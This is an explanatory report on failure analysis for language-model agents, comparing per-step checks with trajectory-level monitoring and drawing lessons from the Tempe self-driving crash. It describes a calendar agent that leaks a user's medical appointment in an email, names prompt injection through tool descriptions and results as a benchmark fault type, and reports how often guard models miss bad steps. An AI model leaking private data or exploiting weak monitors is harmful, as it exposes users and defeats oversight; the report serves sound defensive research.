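# Per-step and trajectory-level failure analysis for language-model agents

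## Agents, steps and the basics of hazard analysis

Failure analysis for language-model agents is the study of how these agents fail, how much harm follows, and when a person or a program could have caught the mistake. An agent is a language model that repeatedly chooses an action, usually a call to another piece of software, and receives the result. A single task can take dozens of actions, each of which depends on what came before. An analyst therefore has to choose whether to examine one action, the whole series, or the loop that connects actions to results. Safety engineers have made similar choices for aircraft, weapons and cars, and researchers have begun to apply one of the oldest tools in safety engineering, failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), to agents.

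### How an agent runs

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) describes an agent as a language model combined with software scaffolding that lets it act on its surroundings, and adds that containing a language model is not enough to make a system an agent. The scaffolding gives the model tools, such as a web search or a database query, and maintains the context, which is the text the model reads before each output. If an output contains a tool call, the scaffolding runs the tool and adds the result to the context. The model then reads the longer context and produces its next output, and so on until the task ends.

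Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, describe a calendar agent that resolves scheduling conflicts after each edit to a user's calendar. It has one tool that lists all events with their details, one that changes an event, and one that sends an email. In their example, the user enters an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease from noon to 1 pm the next day, when a work meeting with a colleague, Bob, is already scheduled. The agent suggests moving the meeting to 3 pm and the user agrees, but the email that notifies colleagues of the change also discloses the appointment. The disclosure involves no attacker and no tool malfunction.

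As a series of tool calls, the case might go as follows. The agent lists the events, and the result adds the titles, times and attendees of both to the context. It asks the user about 3 pm, and the user agrees. It updates the meeting, and the calendar returns a confirmation. Finally, it emails Bob that the meeting has moved because of the user's treatment appointment. Each of these four is a *step*, which consists of one model output, the action it triggers and the result that comes back. A *run* is one execution of an agent on one task. The *trajectory* is the ordered record of all the steps in a run.

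Most research on agent failures analyzes trajectories. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) distinguishes four kinds of information in each recorded step: the model's reasoning, its response or proposed action, the concrete action, and the observation from the environment. Real runs are much longer than the calendar example. Agents that resolve reported issues in software projects often need more than 40 steps, according to the same paper, and the record of a long task can exceed 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes). The same task can also produce different trajectories on different runs, because a model's outputs vary by chance.

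Doshi and colleagues set two rules for the calendar agent. The first governs where information flows. No email may carry private details to a person who is not entitled to them. An event's details must be kept private from anyone who does not attend it, information derived from private information is also private, and only the user can release it. The second rule governs the order of actions and requires the agent to send each attendee one email *directly* after every update of an event.

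### Open and closed loops

A boiler on a timer heats a house for two hours each morning whatever the temperature indoors, while a boiler with a thermostat measures the temperature and switches off when the rooms are warm. Control engineers call the timer system open loop and the thermostat system closed loop. More generally, according to a textbook summary from Caltech, a system is closed loop if its parts connect in a cycle, so that they influence each other, and open loop if something breaks that cycle. The distinction matters for analysing agents because a closed-loop system's outputs change its later inputs.

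An agent operates in a closed loop, because each step can affect later ones in two ways. Its actions change the world, so if the calendar agent moves the wrong meeting, the next listing will show that change. Its outputs and their results also stay in the context, which the model rereads at every later step. When a model instead answers a list of unrelated questions, each in a fresh context, a mistake in one answer doesn't affect the next question. The loop can also help the agent recover, since the same listing that carries an error forward may show the agent that something needs correcting.

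Testers can run open-loop or closed-loop tests on the same model. Stopping a recorded run at each step and asking the model what it would do next is an open-loop test, because the recording fixes every input regardless of the model's answers. A closed-loop test requires a live run or a simulation that responds to the model's actions.

### One row of an FMEA

A failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) tabulates the ways a system can fail. Reliability engineers developed the method in the late 1950s for military systems, and the US Department of Defense's *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis* (1980) is a classic statement of it. For each item in the system, the analyst writes down its function and every *failure mode*, meaning the way a failure shows itself. She then traces the *effect* of each failure on the item, on the next level up and on the whole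 system, and ranks its *severity* by the worst consequence that could follow. The worksheet also includes the failure's causes, the mission phase in which it occurs and the means of detecting it.

The 1980 standard sorts severity into four categories, from catastrophic to minor. Automotive practice uses numbers instead. PTC's *RPNs*, a page of software documentation, describes a scheme in which the analyst scores severity, occurrence and detection from 1 to 10 and multiplies the three scores. A 10 stands for the most severe effect, the most frequent failure, or the failure that is hardest to detect. The product, called the risk priority number, lies between 1 and 1000, and the team deals with the highest numbers first.

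For the calendar agent's email tool, one row might look like this. The scores are illustrative, not measurements.

| Item | Failure mode | Effect | Cause | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send an email | Message contains private details that the recipient should not have | A colleague learns of a medical appointment | Model copies the title of another event into the message | 9 | 3 | 7 | 189 |

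A known weakness of multiplying the scores is that a minor failure can get the same total as a severe one. An email that reaches the right people a few minutes late could score 3 for severity, 9 for occurrence and 7 for detection, which also makes 189, though hardly anyone would rank the two failures equally. Sensemore's *FMEA RPN calculator* explains that the newer handbook of the American and German automotive associations therefore replaces the product with a look-up table, so that low scores for occurrence or detection cannot offset a high severity.

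The Department of Defense excluded software from its FMEA standard, so applying FMEA to an agent extends the original method. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) proposes an "AI-FMEA" that covers failures in data, models and tools. For agents, it adds failures in planning and action.

### What the row leaves out

The row describes the email tool reasonably well, but it has no column for how this email relates to the rest of the run.

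First, a step can be wrong only because of when it happens. For example, an agent might email Bob that the meeting is now at 3 pm before it tries to update the calendar, and the update might then fail. The email was polite, went to the right person and disclosed nothing private, but the agent sent it too early. FMEA does cover some timing failures. The Department of Defense told analysts to consider premature operation, intermittent operation and failure to stop at the prescribed time, and an analyst could enter all of these for the email tool. But this email is premature only relative to the calendar update, which is listed in a separate row.

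Repetition is harder to fit into this analysis. The agent might move the meeting to 3 pm, find a clash, move it to 4 pm, find another clash and move it back, emailing every attendee each time. Both rules hold throughout, but by the evening Bob has twenty messages. The occurrence score does not capture this because it rates how often a failure arises in use, and no single email here is a failure.

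The harm from a bad state also depends on how long it lasts. Between an update and its emails, the attendees have the wrong meeting time, which is harmless for a minute unless the meeting starts in the meantime. In *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026) adapted FMEA to sort the alarms from an agent monitor. They judged that severity, occurrence and detection did not fully capture the operational setting of AI systems, so they rated severity, probability and exposure instead. Exposure covers how many components a failure affects and how long its effects last.

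For the calendar agent, the most serious omission is the context, the text that the model reads. The email tool can leak the appointment only because the first step loaded the appointment's title into the context. In a run where the context contains only the meeting with Bob, the same failure mode of the same tool should get a much lower occurrence score. Doshi and colleagues argue that the risk in agents lies less in individual tool calls than in how the calls are combined, since one tool's output can influence all later reasoning. One conservative remedy they consider is to forbid emails once the agent has listed the events, but this rule concerns a pair of steps and so fits poorly in the row for either one.

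FMEA can address some of these omissions. The 1980 standard allows a functional approach, in which the analyst lists functions instead of parts, so she could treat "move a meeting and tell everyone" as a single function with "an attendee never hears of it" as a failure mode. The standard also covers some combinations of failures. The analyst treats each failure as the only one in the system, but if nobody could detect it, she must also consider a second failure in combination with it. The method is therefore somewhat broader than SaRS's *Applied R&M Manual for Defence Systems* suggests, which lists as a limitation that FMEA can only analyse single point failures. The omissions above are those of an FMEA whose items are single steps or single tools. Larger items would fix some of them, provided that the analyst knows in advance which steps belong together, which is difficult when an agent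 chooses its own sequence of actions.

Leveson and Thomas (2018) argue in *STPA Handbook* that analysing each part of a system separately assumes that the parts operate independently, behave the same alone as in the whole, and have no feedback loops. An agent has feedback loops by construction, so the last assumption fails. Their alternative, system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), models a system as a loop of controller, process and feedback, and looks for control actions that would be unsafe in that loop. Thomas (2020), in *STPA Introduction*, lays out a table in which the analyst records whether each action causes a hazard when the controller fails to provide it, when the controller provides it, when it comes too early, too late or out of order, and when it stops too soon.

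In hazard analysis, a *loss* is damage to something that stakeholders value, and a *hazard* is a system state that can lead to a loss when conditions are unfavourable. The system is in a hazardous state when an email about the appointment is on its way to Bob. The user suffers a loss if Bob reads it, but avoids one by luck if it goes to an address he no longer uses.

### What a judge judges, what it sees, and when

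People often call a safety check "per-step" without saying what they mean. The term can mean that the verdict concerns one step, that the judge (a person, a program or another language model) sees only one step, or that the judging happens at each step instead of at the end. These three properties can vary independently, as four possible checks on the calendar agent show.

| Check | What it judges | What it can see | When it judges |
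|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword filter on outgoing email | One step | That email | Before sending |
| Filter that compares the email with the events listed earlier | One step | The run so far | Before sending |
| Monitor that looks for the required emails after each update | A sequence of steps | The run so far | During the run |
| Reviewer who reads the record | The whole run | The whole trajectory | After the run |

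The keyword filter is a *memoryless check*, which uses only the current step. The second filter is a *check with memory*, which also runs at each step but uses earlier steps as well. The monitor and the reviewer both make a *trajectory-level judgement*, a verdict on a sequence of steps as a whole, and the monitor does so during the run. Per-step and trajectory-level analysis can therefore be combined. A reviewer with the full record can still mark each step, and a monitor that runs at every step can still judge the sequence.

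The calendar agent's two rules place different demands on a judge. A breach of the privacy rule happens in one step, the email, but recognising it may require information from earlier steps. A keyword filter might flag "treatment appointment" but miss "noon with Dr Lee", and it would need the calendar listing to check whether Bob attends that event. Doshi and colleagues expect a language-model judge to err in both directions, missing a sensitive title in one email and blocking a harmless one in another. No single step breaks the notification rule on its own. The breach occurs when the agent updates an event and then does something else before sending the required emails. Because the emails must come directly after the update, a monitor can detect the breach at that next step, without waiting for the end of the run.

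A judge may also see more than one run. Boston and colleagues tested an early-stage auditing agent on 220 runs over synthetic documents, some with planted errors. Monitors that looked within a run produced many low-severity findings. Those that compared runs produced few findings, but 24% of them were critical, and a monitor for structural faults found the same gap between components in every run. Defects in the system masked the planted errors, so monitors at every level failed to distinguish the documents containing them from clean ones. The percentages will not transfer to other systems, because they come from a single immature one with known faults, but the kind of failure a monitor found did depend on how much it could see.

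The choice between rating single steps and rating whole runs has a precedent in self-driving cars. Developers rated perception, the software that recognises objects on the road, frame by frame, but crashes, including the fatal one in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, came from sequences of frames. Rating the safety of agents step by step may repeat that error, but the analogy can't settle the question, because an agent's step is not a camera frame and a check with memory already has more information than a single frame provides. The answer depends on whether agents' dangerous failures occur in single steps, over whole runs, or in the loop between the agent and its surroundings, and on how much of each a judge can detect in time to act.

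## What perception safety learned from rating single frames

Perception software in a self-driving car turns sensor readings into a list of nearby objects, each with a position and a label. A *frame* is one reading together with the resulting list, and a car may process ten frames a second. Developers usually rate the software on recordings. People mark the objects in each frame, and a program counts the objects the software found, those it missed, and those it reported that weren't there. The results are averaged over frames, so they don't show the order in which the errors occurred.

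### The Tempe crash

Just before 10 pm on 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a multi-lane road. The car was driving itself at about 45 mph, with an operator behind the wheel to supervise. The *Vehicle Automation Report* from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from data that the car recorded.

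After detecting an object, Uber's software tracked its position and speed and labelled it a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". Most labels came with a goal. For example, a vehicle in a traffic lane got the goal of following that lane. The software then predicted the object's path from its goal and its *tracking history*, meaning its earlier positions, and changed the car's plan if the object's path crossed the car's.

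But whenever an object's label changed, the software stopped using its tracking history. The software also assigned no goal to objects labeled "other", so it assumed they were standing still and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path.

Radar made the first detection of the woman. The later labels came from lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
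|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between standing still and the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane to the left |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's path |
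| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

The sensors detected the woman almost six seconds before impact, when the car was more than 100 metres away. But each time the software changed her label, it restarted its prediction from a single position, which gives no direction of travel. When a label lasted long enough for some history to build up, the software combined that history with the goal it assumed for a vehicle or a bicycle, and so expected her to travel up the left lane. Neither prediction put her in front of the car. The software never labelled her a pedestrian, because it wasn't designed to account for people who cross away from a crosswalk.

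At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around what it had classified as a stationary object. At 1.2 seconds the label changed again, the predicted path now lay in the car's lane, and the car could no longer steer around her. The software recognised an emergency but suppressed braking for one second. Uber's engineers had built in this delay so that the software could verify the hazard and the operator could take over, because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. When the second ran out, the car still did not brake hard, because the design allowed emergency braking only where it could prevent the collision altogether. Otherwise, the design called for an audible alert and a gradual slowdown. The operator took the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, at 39 mph, and braked 0.7 seconds after impact.

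The entries at 2.6 and 2.5 seconds have the same wrong label, so a frame score that compares labels with the truth would rate them equally. Yet the software predicted a stationary object from the first and a moving object from the second, because only the first came straight after a change of label. A test that checked only whether the software had detected something at the woman's position would have found little wrong with either entry.

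Uber later changed the path prediction so that an object's earlier positions count even when its label changes. It also removed the one-second suppression and allowed emergency braking to soften a crash that the car cannot avoid. When investigators asked what difference the changes would have made, Uber ran the recorded sensor data through its software of September 2018. The company reported that this version would have recognised the woman as a pedestrian about 88 metres away, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, and predicted that she would cross the car's path. It also reported that controlled braking would have begun more than 4 seconds before impact. The simulation was Uber's own, and the new software included other changes and also got the label right, so it is unclear from the result how much of the improvement came from keeping the history.

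The crash is also weaker evidence against frame-by-frame rating than people sometimes claim. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, the probable cause was that the operator failed to watch the road because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. She looked up about one second before impact. The contributing factors include Uber's inadequate safety risk assessment, ineffective oversight of its operators and lack of measures against their complacency, but not the way it scored its perception software. More narrowly, the timeline shows that a car can detect a person several seconds before impact, keep tracking her, and still fail to predict her path because of how its software connects one frame to the next.

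### From a wrong frame to a crash

A developer arguing that a car is safe has to make a claim about crashes, while tests of a detector support claims about images. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) presents a method for connecting the two that defines errors at three levels.

A *misperception* is a frame in which the software's output differs from the truth. A *frame misperception pattern* defines a class of misperceptions, such as failing to detect an object within 20 metres of the car. A *misperception pattern* is a condition on a sequence of frames, so it can describe an error that extends over time. For example, the condition might be that the software fails to detect such an object in at least 30% of the frames.

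Whether a pattern is dangerous depends on the traffic, so Salay and colleagues pair each pattern with a hazardous scenario, a situation in which some wrong move by the car would lead to a crash. In their example, a car is waiting to turn left across oncoming traffic. If the software misses an approaching car for one frame, the next frame will probably correct the error. But if it misses the car, or misjudges its speed, for long enough to treat the road as clear, the waiting car turns and the two collide.

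The probability of a crash that arises in this way is a product of three factors:

P(crash given scenario and pattern) × P(pattern given scenario) × P(scenario)

For the left turn, the first factor is how often a crash follows when the car faces such a turn and the software makes the whole sequence of errors. The second is how often the software makes that sequence when the car faces such a turn. The third is how often the car faces such a turn. The product follows from the chain rule of probability, so it holds exactly, whether or not the factors are independent. If the scenarios do not overlap, the total risk from perception is the sum of the products for all listed scenarios plus an allowance for unlisted ones. As a starting point for that allowance, the paper mentions a US government typology of pre-crash situations that covers 99.4% of reported light-vehicle crashes. The remaining 0.6%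 is a fair estimate only if automated cars crash in the same situations as human drivers.

Of the three factors, the middle one depends most directly on the detector. The analyst can measure how often the detector errs in a single frame but needs to know how often it produces a pattern of errors, and no general formula converts the first rate into the second.

### Five misses in a row

Suppose two detectors each miss the car ahead in 10% of frames, and that five misses in a row are hazardous. If the first detector's misses are independent, its chance of missing five given frames is 0.1⁵, or 0.00001. If the second detector's misses are fully dependent, so that missing the first frame means missing the next four, its chance is 0.1. Both detectors have the same frame score, but the second is ten thousand times more likely to miss all five frames.

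Over 1,000 encounters of five frames each, both detectors will miss the car in about 500 of the 5,000 frames. The independent detector's misses are spread across encounters, so it misses a car in all five frames only about once in 100,000 encounters. The dependent detector misses about 100 cars in all five frames and sees the other 900 in every frame. Real detectors fall somewhere in between, but even partial dependence makes complete misses much more common. If a miss in one frame raises the chance of a miss in the next to 80%, the chance of missing all five is about 4%.

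How much misses depend on each other is partly determined by their cause. Salay and colleagues treat rain as disturbing each frame separately, whereas an oncoming car with a poorly reflecting surface causes the same problem in every frame. Many cars have a tracker, which keeps an object in the car's model of the road for a while after the detector loses it. The tracker helps much more with rain than with the poorly reflecting car, because it can easily bridge a few scattered misses but loses the object once a run of misses outlasts its memory.

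In a case study, Salay and colleagues analysed a lidar-based detector in a car approaching a stopped vehicle at up to 40 km/h. They calculated that a 0.48-second interruption in braking, or five frames at ten frames a second, can make a collision unavoidable. The tracker drops an object only after nine consecutive misses, so to cause such an interruption the detector must miss the stopped vehicle in at least 14 frames during an approach of at most 55.

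On recorded street scenes, the detector missed the car ahead in 5.2% of ordinary frames and 4.5% of crowded ones. Salay and colleagues raised these rates to 6.7% and 11% to allow for sampling error. The rate for crowded scenes rose more because the test set had only 67 such frames. If misses are independent, the chance of 14 or more in one approach is at most about 1 in 87,000 in ordinary scenes and 1 in 485 in crowded ones, and about 1 in 10,000 overall. Crowded scenes account for nearly 90% of the overall chance, mainly because their small sample required such a large allowance for error.

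Most of the other assumptions are conservative. For instance, the calculation counts every occurrence of the pattern as a crash and places a stopped vehicle at every intersection. The independence assumption instead understates the risk. Salay and colleagues acknowledge that it fails for unusual-looking cars, where one miss probably means that the detector will miss the car in every later frame too. If that held for all cars, the same frame scores would give a probability of about 7 in 100 per approach, about 700 times the published figure. That is an extreme case, since few vehicles look odd to a detector, but the study's frame scores can't be used to determine which figure is closer to the true probability.

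### Do scores on recordings predict driving?

The argument so far rests on one crash and some arithmetic. A more systematic check is to score many driving systems on recordings (an open-loop test), let each drive in a simulator that responds to its actions (a closed-loop test), and compare the results of the two tests.

The comparison matters because developers rely heavily on recordings. They can run many versions of the software on the same data, and simulators poorly reproduce how weather and light affect real sensors. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein, 2021) found no common method for testing perception on the road and no agreed criterion for when perception is good enough. A draft of UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, required manufacturers to report the rates of missed objects and false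 detections but left other metrics optional.

In an early large comparison, *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) trained 45 neural networks to steer a simulated car from camera images. They compared each network's steering error on recorded drives with its success at reaching destinations in an unfamiliar town. Among the better half of the models, the correlation between the usual error measure and success was only 0.39 in absolute value, where 1 would be a perfect linear relation. Two of the networks had similar errors on recordings, but one completed most of its trials and the other crashed in all of them, typically because it turned at the wrong moment or in the wrong direction.

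The correlation rose sharply, to 0.77, when Codevilla and colleagues added images from cameras pointed 30 degrees to the left and right. These images resemble what the car would see after it had begun to veer off course. Expert drivers seldom veer off course, so a recording of good driving contains few of the situations that follow a mistake and can't show whether a system recovers from one.

Another of their results suggests that scoring sequences instead of single frames may not solve the problem. Codevilla and colleagues reasoned, much as in the five-miss example, that random steering errors cancel out while a steady pull to one side ends in a crash, so they built a metric that adds up the errors over successive frames. It predicted driving no better than a simple average of the absolute errors. One possible reason is that the metric still uses images recorded along the expert's route,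 whereas the camera on a car that is veering off would record different ones.

Later studies mostly agree that simple error measures predict little. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, recount that Dauner and colleagues found no meaningful correlation in 2023 between how well a planner drove in closed loop and how far its planned route was from the one a human took. In a planning competition that year, the method that ranked first on recordings drove poorly in closed loop. Li and colleagues then showed that a small network could match the best open-loop results on a standard dataset using only the car's own speed and acceleration, with no information about the road.

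In their own study, Wang and colleagues compared published results from two benchmarks. Across seven systems, the rank correlation between route error and closed-loop driving score was −0.36. This is in the expected direction, but with so few systems, a correlation of that size could easily be chance. They then examined the score from NAVSIM, a newer open-loop benchmark that rates four seconds of planned driving against recorded traffic. The NAVSIM score drops to zero if the plan causes a collision or leaves the road, and otherwise depends on safety margins, comfort and progress. Across eight systems, its rank correlation with the closed-loop driving score was 0.90.

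So an open-loop score can predict closed-loop driving fairly well if it is based on the right things. It also helps that the score covers four seconds of planned motion rather than one frame. One exception was SafeDrive, which had the best scores of the eight systems for avoiding collisions, staying on the road and keeping its distance, but came only fifth in closed loop. Wang and colleagues attribute this to excessive caution, which barely lowered its score on the recordings but led to penalties for slow driving in the simulator.

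Wang and colleagues suggest a "snowball effect" as part of the explanation. A car that drives slightly too slowly for four seconds loses about 2% of one part of its open-loop score. Over a whole route, the same habit makes it miss a green light, wait through the red, fall behind schedule, collect penalties and finally run out of time. The other drivers also matter, because in a recording they follow their original paths whatever the tested car does, so a driver whom the car cuts off never brakes or swerves. Wang and colleagues call the snowball effect a candidate mechanism because their data are correlations and cannot establish the cause.

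In the study, NAVSIM's collision score alone had a rank correlation of only 0.45 with closed-loop driving, against 0.83 for progress, but the collision figure needs some care. All eight systems scored between 97.8 and 99.5 on collisions, which leaves little variation to correlate with the closed-loop score. That score also rewards finishing the route, so it isn't a crash rate. The ranking of the components could well change with more results, because there were only eight systems and repeat runs of the same system can differ by about five points.

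Comparisons within a single system give mixed results. Wang and colleagues cite a 2025 report from Waymo, the self-driving company, in which open-loop error and closed-loop failures follow a regular mathematical relation as developers add data and computing power to one family of models, but the relation doesn't hold between families. *iPad* (2025), which introduces a driving model of that name, reports that open-loop collision scores correlated negatively with closed-loop performance across saved versions of the model, while progress correlated positively. The suggested reason is again that recorded traffic doesn't react. The tested versions all came from late in training, when the model had stabilised, so the differences between them may have been small.

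These studies mostly test systems that choose where to drive, and none isolates the perception software, so they provide only indirect evidence about the Tempe problem. They directly examine the gap between answering correctly on a recording and acting well when each action changes what comes next. A language-model agent's actions also change what it faces next.

### Can a frame score take account of risk?

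A defender of frame scores can accept all of this and reply that engineers could still score single frames but give more weight to the errors that can kill. A conventional score counts a missed pedestrian in front of the car the same as a missed van parked far behind it.

Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues (2020) proposed a score of this kind in *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems*. They cite the changing labels in the Tempe crash and argue that evaluation should have paid more attention to development over time and to the consistency of labels. Their metric starts from standard measures of detection and tracking. If the software misses an object on a collision course, they multiply the score for that frame by a factor that depends on the likely injury, from 0.9 for almost no effect down to 0 for a probable death. Correct detections in the same frame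 therefore can't offset a miss that would probably be fatal. The metric also accounts for how long the software takes to detect an object.

*EPSM* (Gamerdinger, Teufel et al., 2025) simplified the approach and added lane-marking detection. Each missed object gets a weight equal to its criticality times its severity, and the worst miss in a scene counts sixteen times as much as an ordinary one. For vehicles, criticality is near its maximum when a possible collision is one second away, half the maximum at 2.5 seconds and close to zero at four. Pedestrians have a separate rule based on distance. In the paper's tests on simulated accidents, the metric identified dangerous errors that conventional scores missed.

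EPSM leaves out tracking, on the grounds that tracking quality depends strongly on detection quality. That is probably true on average, but in Tempe the sensors kept detecting the woman while the software kept discarding her tracking history. EPSM's time scale is also open to question, because a weight that falls to zero at four seconds emphasizes the moments when a crash is close. In Uber's re-simulation, the revised software had already begun to brake by then.

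Salay and colleagues derive risk-aware frame scores in the opposite direction. They start with the crash, work back to the pattern of errors that would cause it, and then define which frame errors to count. In the stopped-car scenario, a frame counts as bad if the detector misses the vehicle directly ahead, and errors elsewhere in the scene don't count. They also test separately under conditions that affect perception, such as crowding. Because each score has a known place in the three-factor product, a developer can calculate how much improving it would reduce the estimated risk of a crash.

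This is the strongest version of the reply. It accounts for which errors matter and in which situations, and it explains why a well-designed open-loop score can do as well as NAVSIM's. But weighting alone can't distinguish the detectors in the five-miss example. Both miss the same car in the same share of frames at every distance, so their averages are equal whatever weight an engineer gives each miss. To tell them apart, a metric has to score more than one frame at a time. Volk and colleagues do this by including detection time, and Salay and colleagues by specifying how frame errors combine into a pattern.

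### The lesson as a prediction about agents

Perception research therefore supports the testable prediction that two agents with the same severity-weighted error rate per step may differ widely in how often their runs end in harm. The way errors follow one another should account for much of the difference. The research doesn't support the broader claim that rating small units is always a mistake.

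To test this, a researcher would have both agents perform the same tasks in live runs, because replaying recorded steps would hide any effect of one error on the next. She would then compare each agent's error rate directly after an error with its average error rate. If the two rates are equal, the errors are scattered like the independent detector's misses, and a good step score should capture most of what matters about the agent's failures. If errors cluster, she could examine whether the clusters cause the harm, and the three-factor product might then be worth adapting to agents.

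The prediction would be wrong if agents with equal step scores did about equal harm. It would also matter much less in practice if nearly every harmful run contained a step that a check could recognise as dangerous by looking at that step alone, because blocking it would prevent the harm regardless of the pattern of other errors.

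## The case for checking each step

An agent does harm by taking a particular action, such as sending an email or deleting a folder. A check that runs just before the action can stop it, whereas a reviewer who reads the finished record can only report that it happened. Checking each step can work even if only one step in a run is recognisably dangerous, provided that blocking that step prevents the harm.

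Steps are also easy to test. A developer can store a proposed tool call with the text that preceded it, and try a new check on thousands of such records without starting the agent or touching a real calendar. Checking each step also makes faults easier to locate. If a filter lets through an email about a medical appointment, the developer knows which filter to repair, while a verdict of "unsafe" on a 40-step run leaves her to search for the cause.

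### Current practice

Much of the practice of checking each step comes from chatbots. A single-prompt safety benchmark sends a model a harmful request and scores its one answer. A *guard model*, such as Llama Guard, is a separate model that labels text, usually the user's prompt or the main model's answer, as safe or unsafe. For agents, developers also require a person or a program to approve individual tool calls before they run. A person who approves one call after another may lose attention, as the operator in the Uber car did. During training, step-level reward models score each step of a model's work as well as, or instead of, the final result.

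Recent papers disagree about how dominant this practice still is. *TRACE* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) states that most guardrails still classify single turns or filter inputs and outputs, and that they usually examine only the current turn or a short stretch of context. Help Net Security's *NVIDIA research shows how agentic AI fails under attack* reports a similar complaint from a team at NVIDIA and Lakera AI, that traditional tests look at prompts and responses and miss risks from tools and memory. *Unsafer in Many Turns* argues that existing benchmarks overlook the risks of multi-turn attacks, and introduces a benchmark that converts harmful single-turn tasks into such attacks.

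*ToolSafe* (Mou, Xue and colleagues, 2026) describes the opposite gap, in which guards built for agents typically need a complete plan or trajectory, so few can check a single tool call before it runs. Some benchmarks, such as *ATBench* (2026), likewise label whole trajectories as safe or unsafe but not individual steps. *UniGuard* (2026) uses *ATBench* to test whether a guard detects failures that the user's instruction doesn't reveal.

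Each of these papers describes the gap its own method fills, and none counts what developers deploy. The two accounts are compatible if they concern different products. General-purpose guards mostly rate messages, and many guards made for agents rate completed records.

A filter made for messages can also miss what matters about an action. *AgentTrust* (2026) points out that Llama Guard classifies a command that deletes every file on a machine based on the surrounding text, not on the deletion being irreversible. The fault is in what the filter looks for, and a better filter could still check one step at a time.

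### Guards tested in the middle of a run

In *TraceSafe*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested whether guards detect a bad step in context. They compared 13 general language models acting as guards with 7 specialised guardrails on TraceSafe-Bench, their benchmark of more than 1,000 partial trajectories.

To build it, the researchers ran five models on multi-step tasks from a public test of tool use and kept only the runs in which every call was correct. A program then went through each run step by step, checked which kinds of fault could plausibly occur there, inserted one and cut the record off at that point. A language model supplied some of the content, such as a believable wrong value, but fixed code made the edit, so the researchers know which step is bad without asking a judge. The guard receives the user's request, the tool descriptions, the earlier steps and the proposed action,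 which makes it a check with memory in this report's terms.

The faults fall into 12 types in four groups. One group is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a tool's description or results. The others are privacy leaks, invented tools or arguments, and inconsistent interfaces, such as an outdated payment tool listed beside its replacement. In one type of privacy leak, which resembles the calendar case, the agent finds internal data in an earlier result and passes it to a tool that doesn't need it.

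On a plain yes-or-no question, the guards did poorly. Chen and colleagues report balanced accuracy, the average of the share of bad traces that a guard flags and the share of benign traces that it passes, so a coin flip scores 50%. The scores ranged from about 46% to 63%. (The published averages for bad traces appear to include the benign ones in many rows. Correcting this would move some scores by up to about four points and leave them all low.)

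Most guards flagged either far too many traces or far too few. In one version of the question, a small general model, Qwen3-1.7B, flagged 99% of the bad traces and all of the benign ones. GPT-5 mini flagged 83% of the benign traces in that version and half of them in the other. Llama's 8-billion-parameter guardrail passed 98% of the benign traces, but it caught all the bad traces of only one type, about a third of another, and at most 7% of each of the other ten.

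But the scores depend heavily on the question. When Chen and colleagues asked for the broad category of risk instead of a yes or no, Qwen3-14B's score rose from about 48% to 84%, and it passed 84% of benign traces, up from at most 14%. Naming the categories probably gave the model something definite to look for. The gain wasn't universal, since Gemini 3 Flash reached only 56%. Still, the low yes-or-no scores are a poor guide to what a guard can do when given a clear rule.

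Chen and colleagues also found that a guard's performance correlated strongly (0.79) with its skill at handling structured data, but hardly at all with its resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. This makes sense if a guard has to parse the fields of a tool call before it can judge them. Chen and colleagues conclude that general models consistently beat specialised guardrails, although the yes-or-no scores don't show this clearly, because a guardrail that passes nearly everything still gets a middling balanced accuracy.

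Their third finding, which matters most for checks with memory, is that accuracy held up on longer trajectories and improved at later steps. They attribute this to models paying more attention to the agent's behaviour and less to the tool descriptions. However, Hong and colleagues report that on a different benchmark, the safety rate of a guard with a running memory fell from 78% to 55% as the context grew.

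Each bad trace in TraceSafe-Bench has one planted fault, at its last step, so the benchmark measures how well guards recognise bad steps. It provides no evidence about how often real harm comes from a series of steps that are each acceptable.

### Guards trained on tool calls

Several guards from 2026 check individual tool calls. Mou and colleagues trained TS-Guard to detect unsafe calls before they run, and paired it with TS-Flow, which returns the guard's feedback to the agent so it can try something else.

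In *StepGuard*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model that can check either a proposed call or a finished trajectory. A guard could do well in training by learning that certain tools are suspicious, so the team generated trajectories in matched groups. An unsafe trajectory and two safe ones share the same history up to the risky step. In one safe version the agent refuses the risky action, and in the other it recognises the danger and finishes the task another way. A separate harmless trajectory uses the same tools. The matched cases differ in the action itself, so the guard has to learn to judge the action.

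The accuracy figures below, in percent, are averages over two benchmarks of single steps and three of whole trajectories.

| Guard | Single steps | Whole trajectories |
|---|---|---|
| StepGuard | 84.8 | 83.0 |
| TS-Guard | 84.0 | 71.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.3 | 83.0 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 77.6 | 46.5 |
| AgentDoG | 52.5 | 74.1 |

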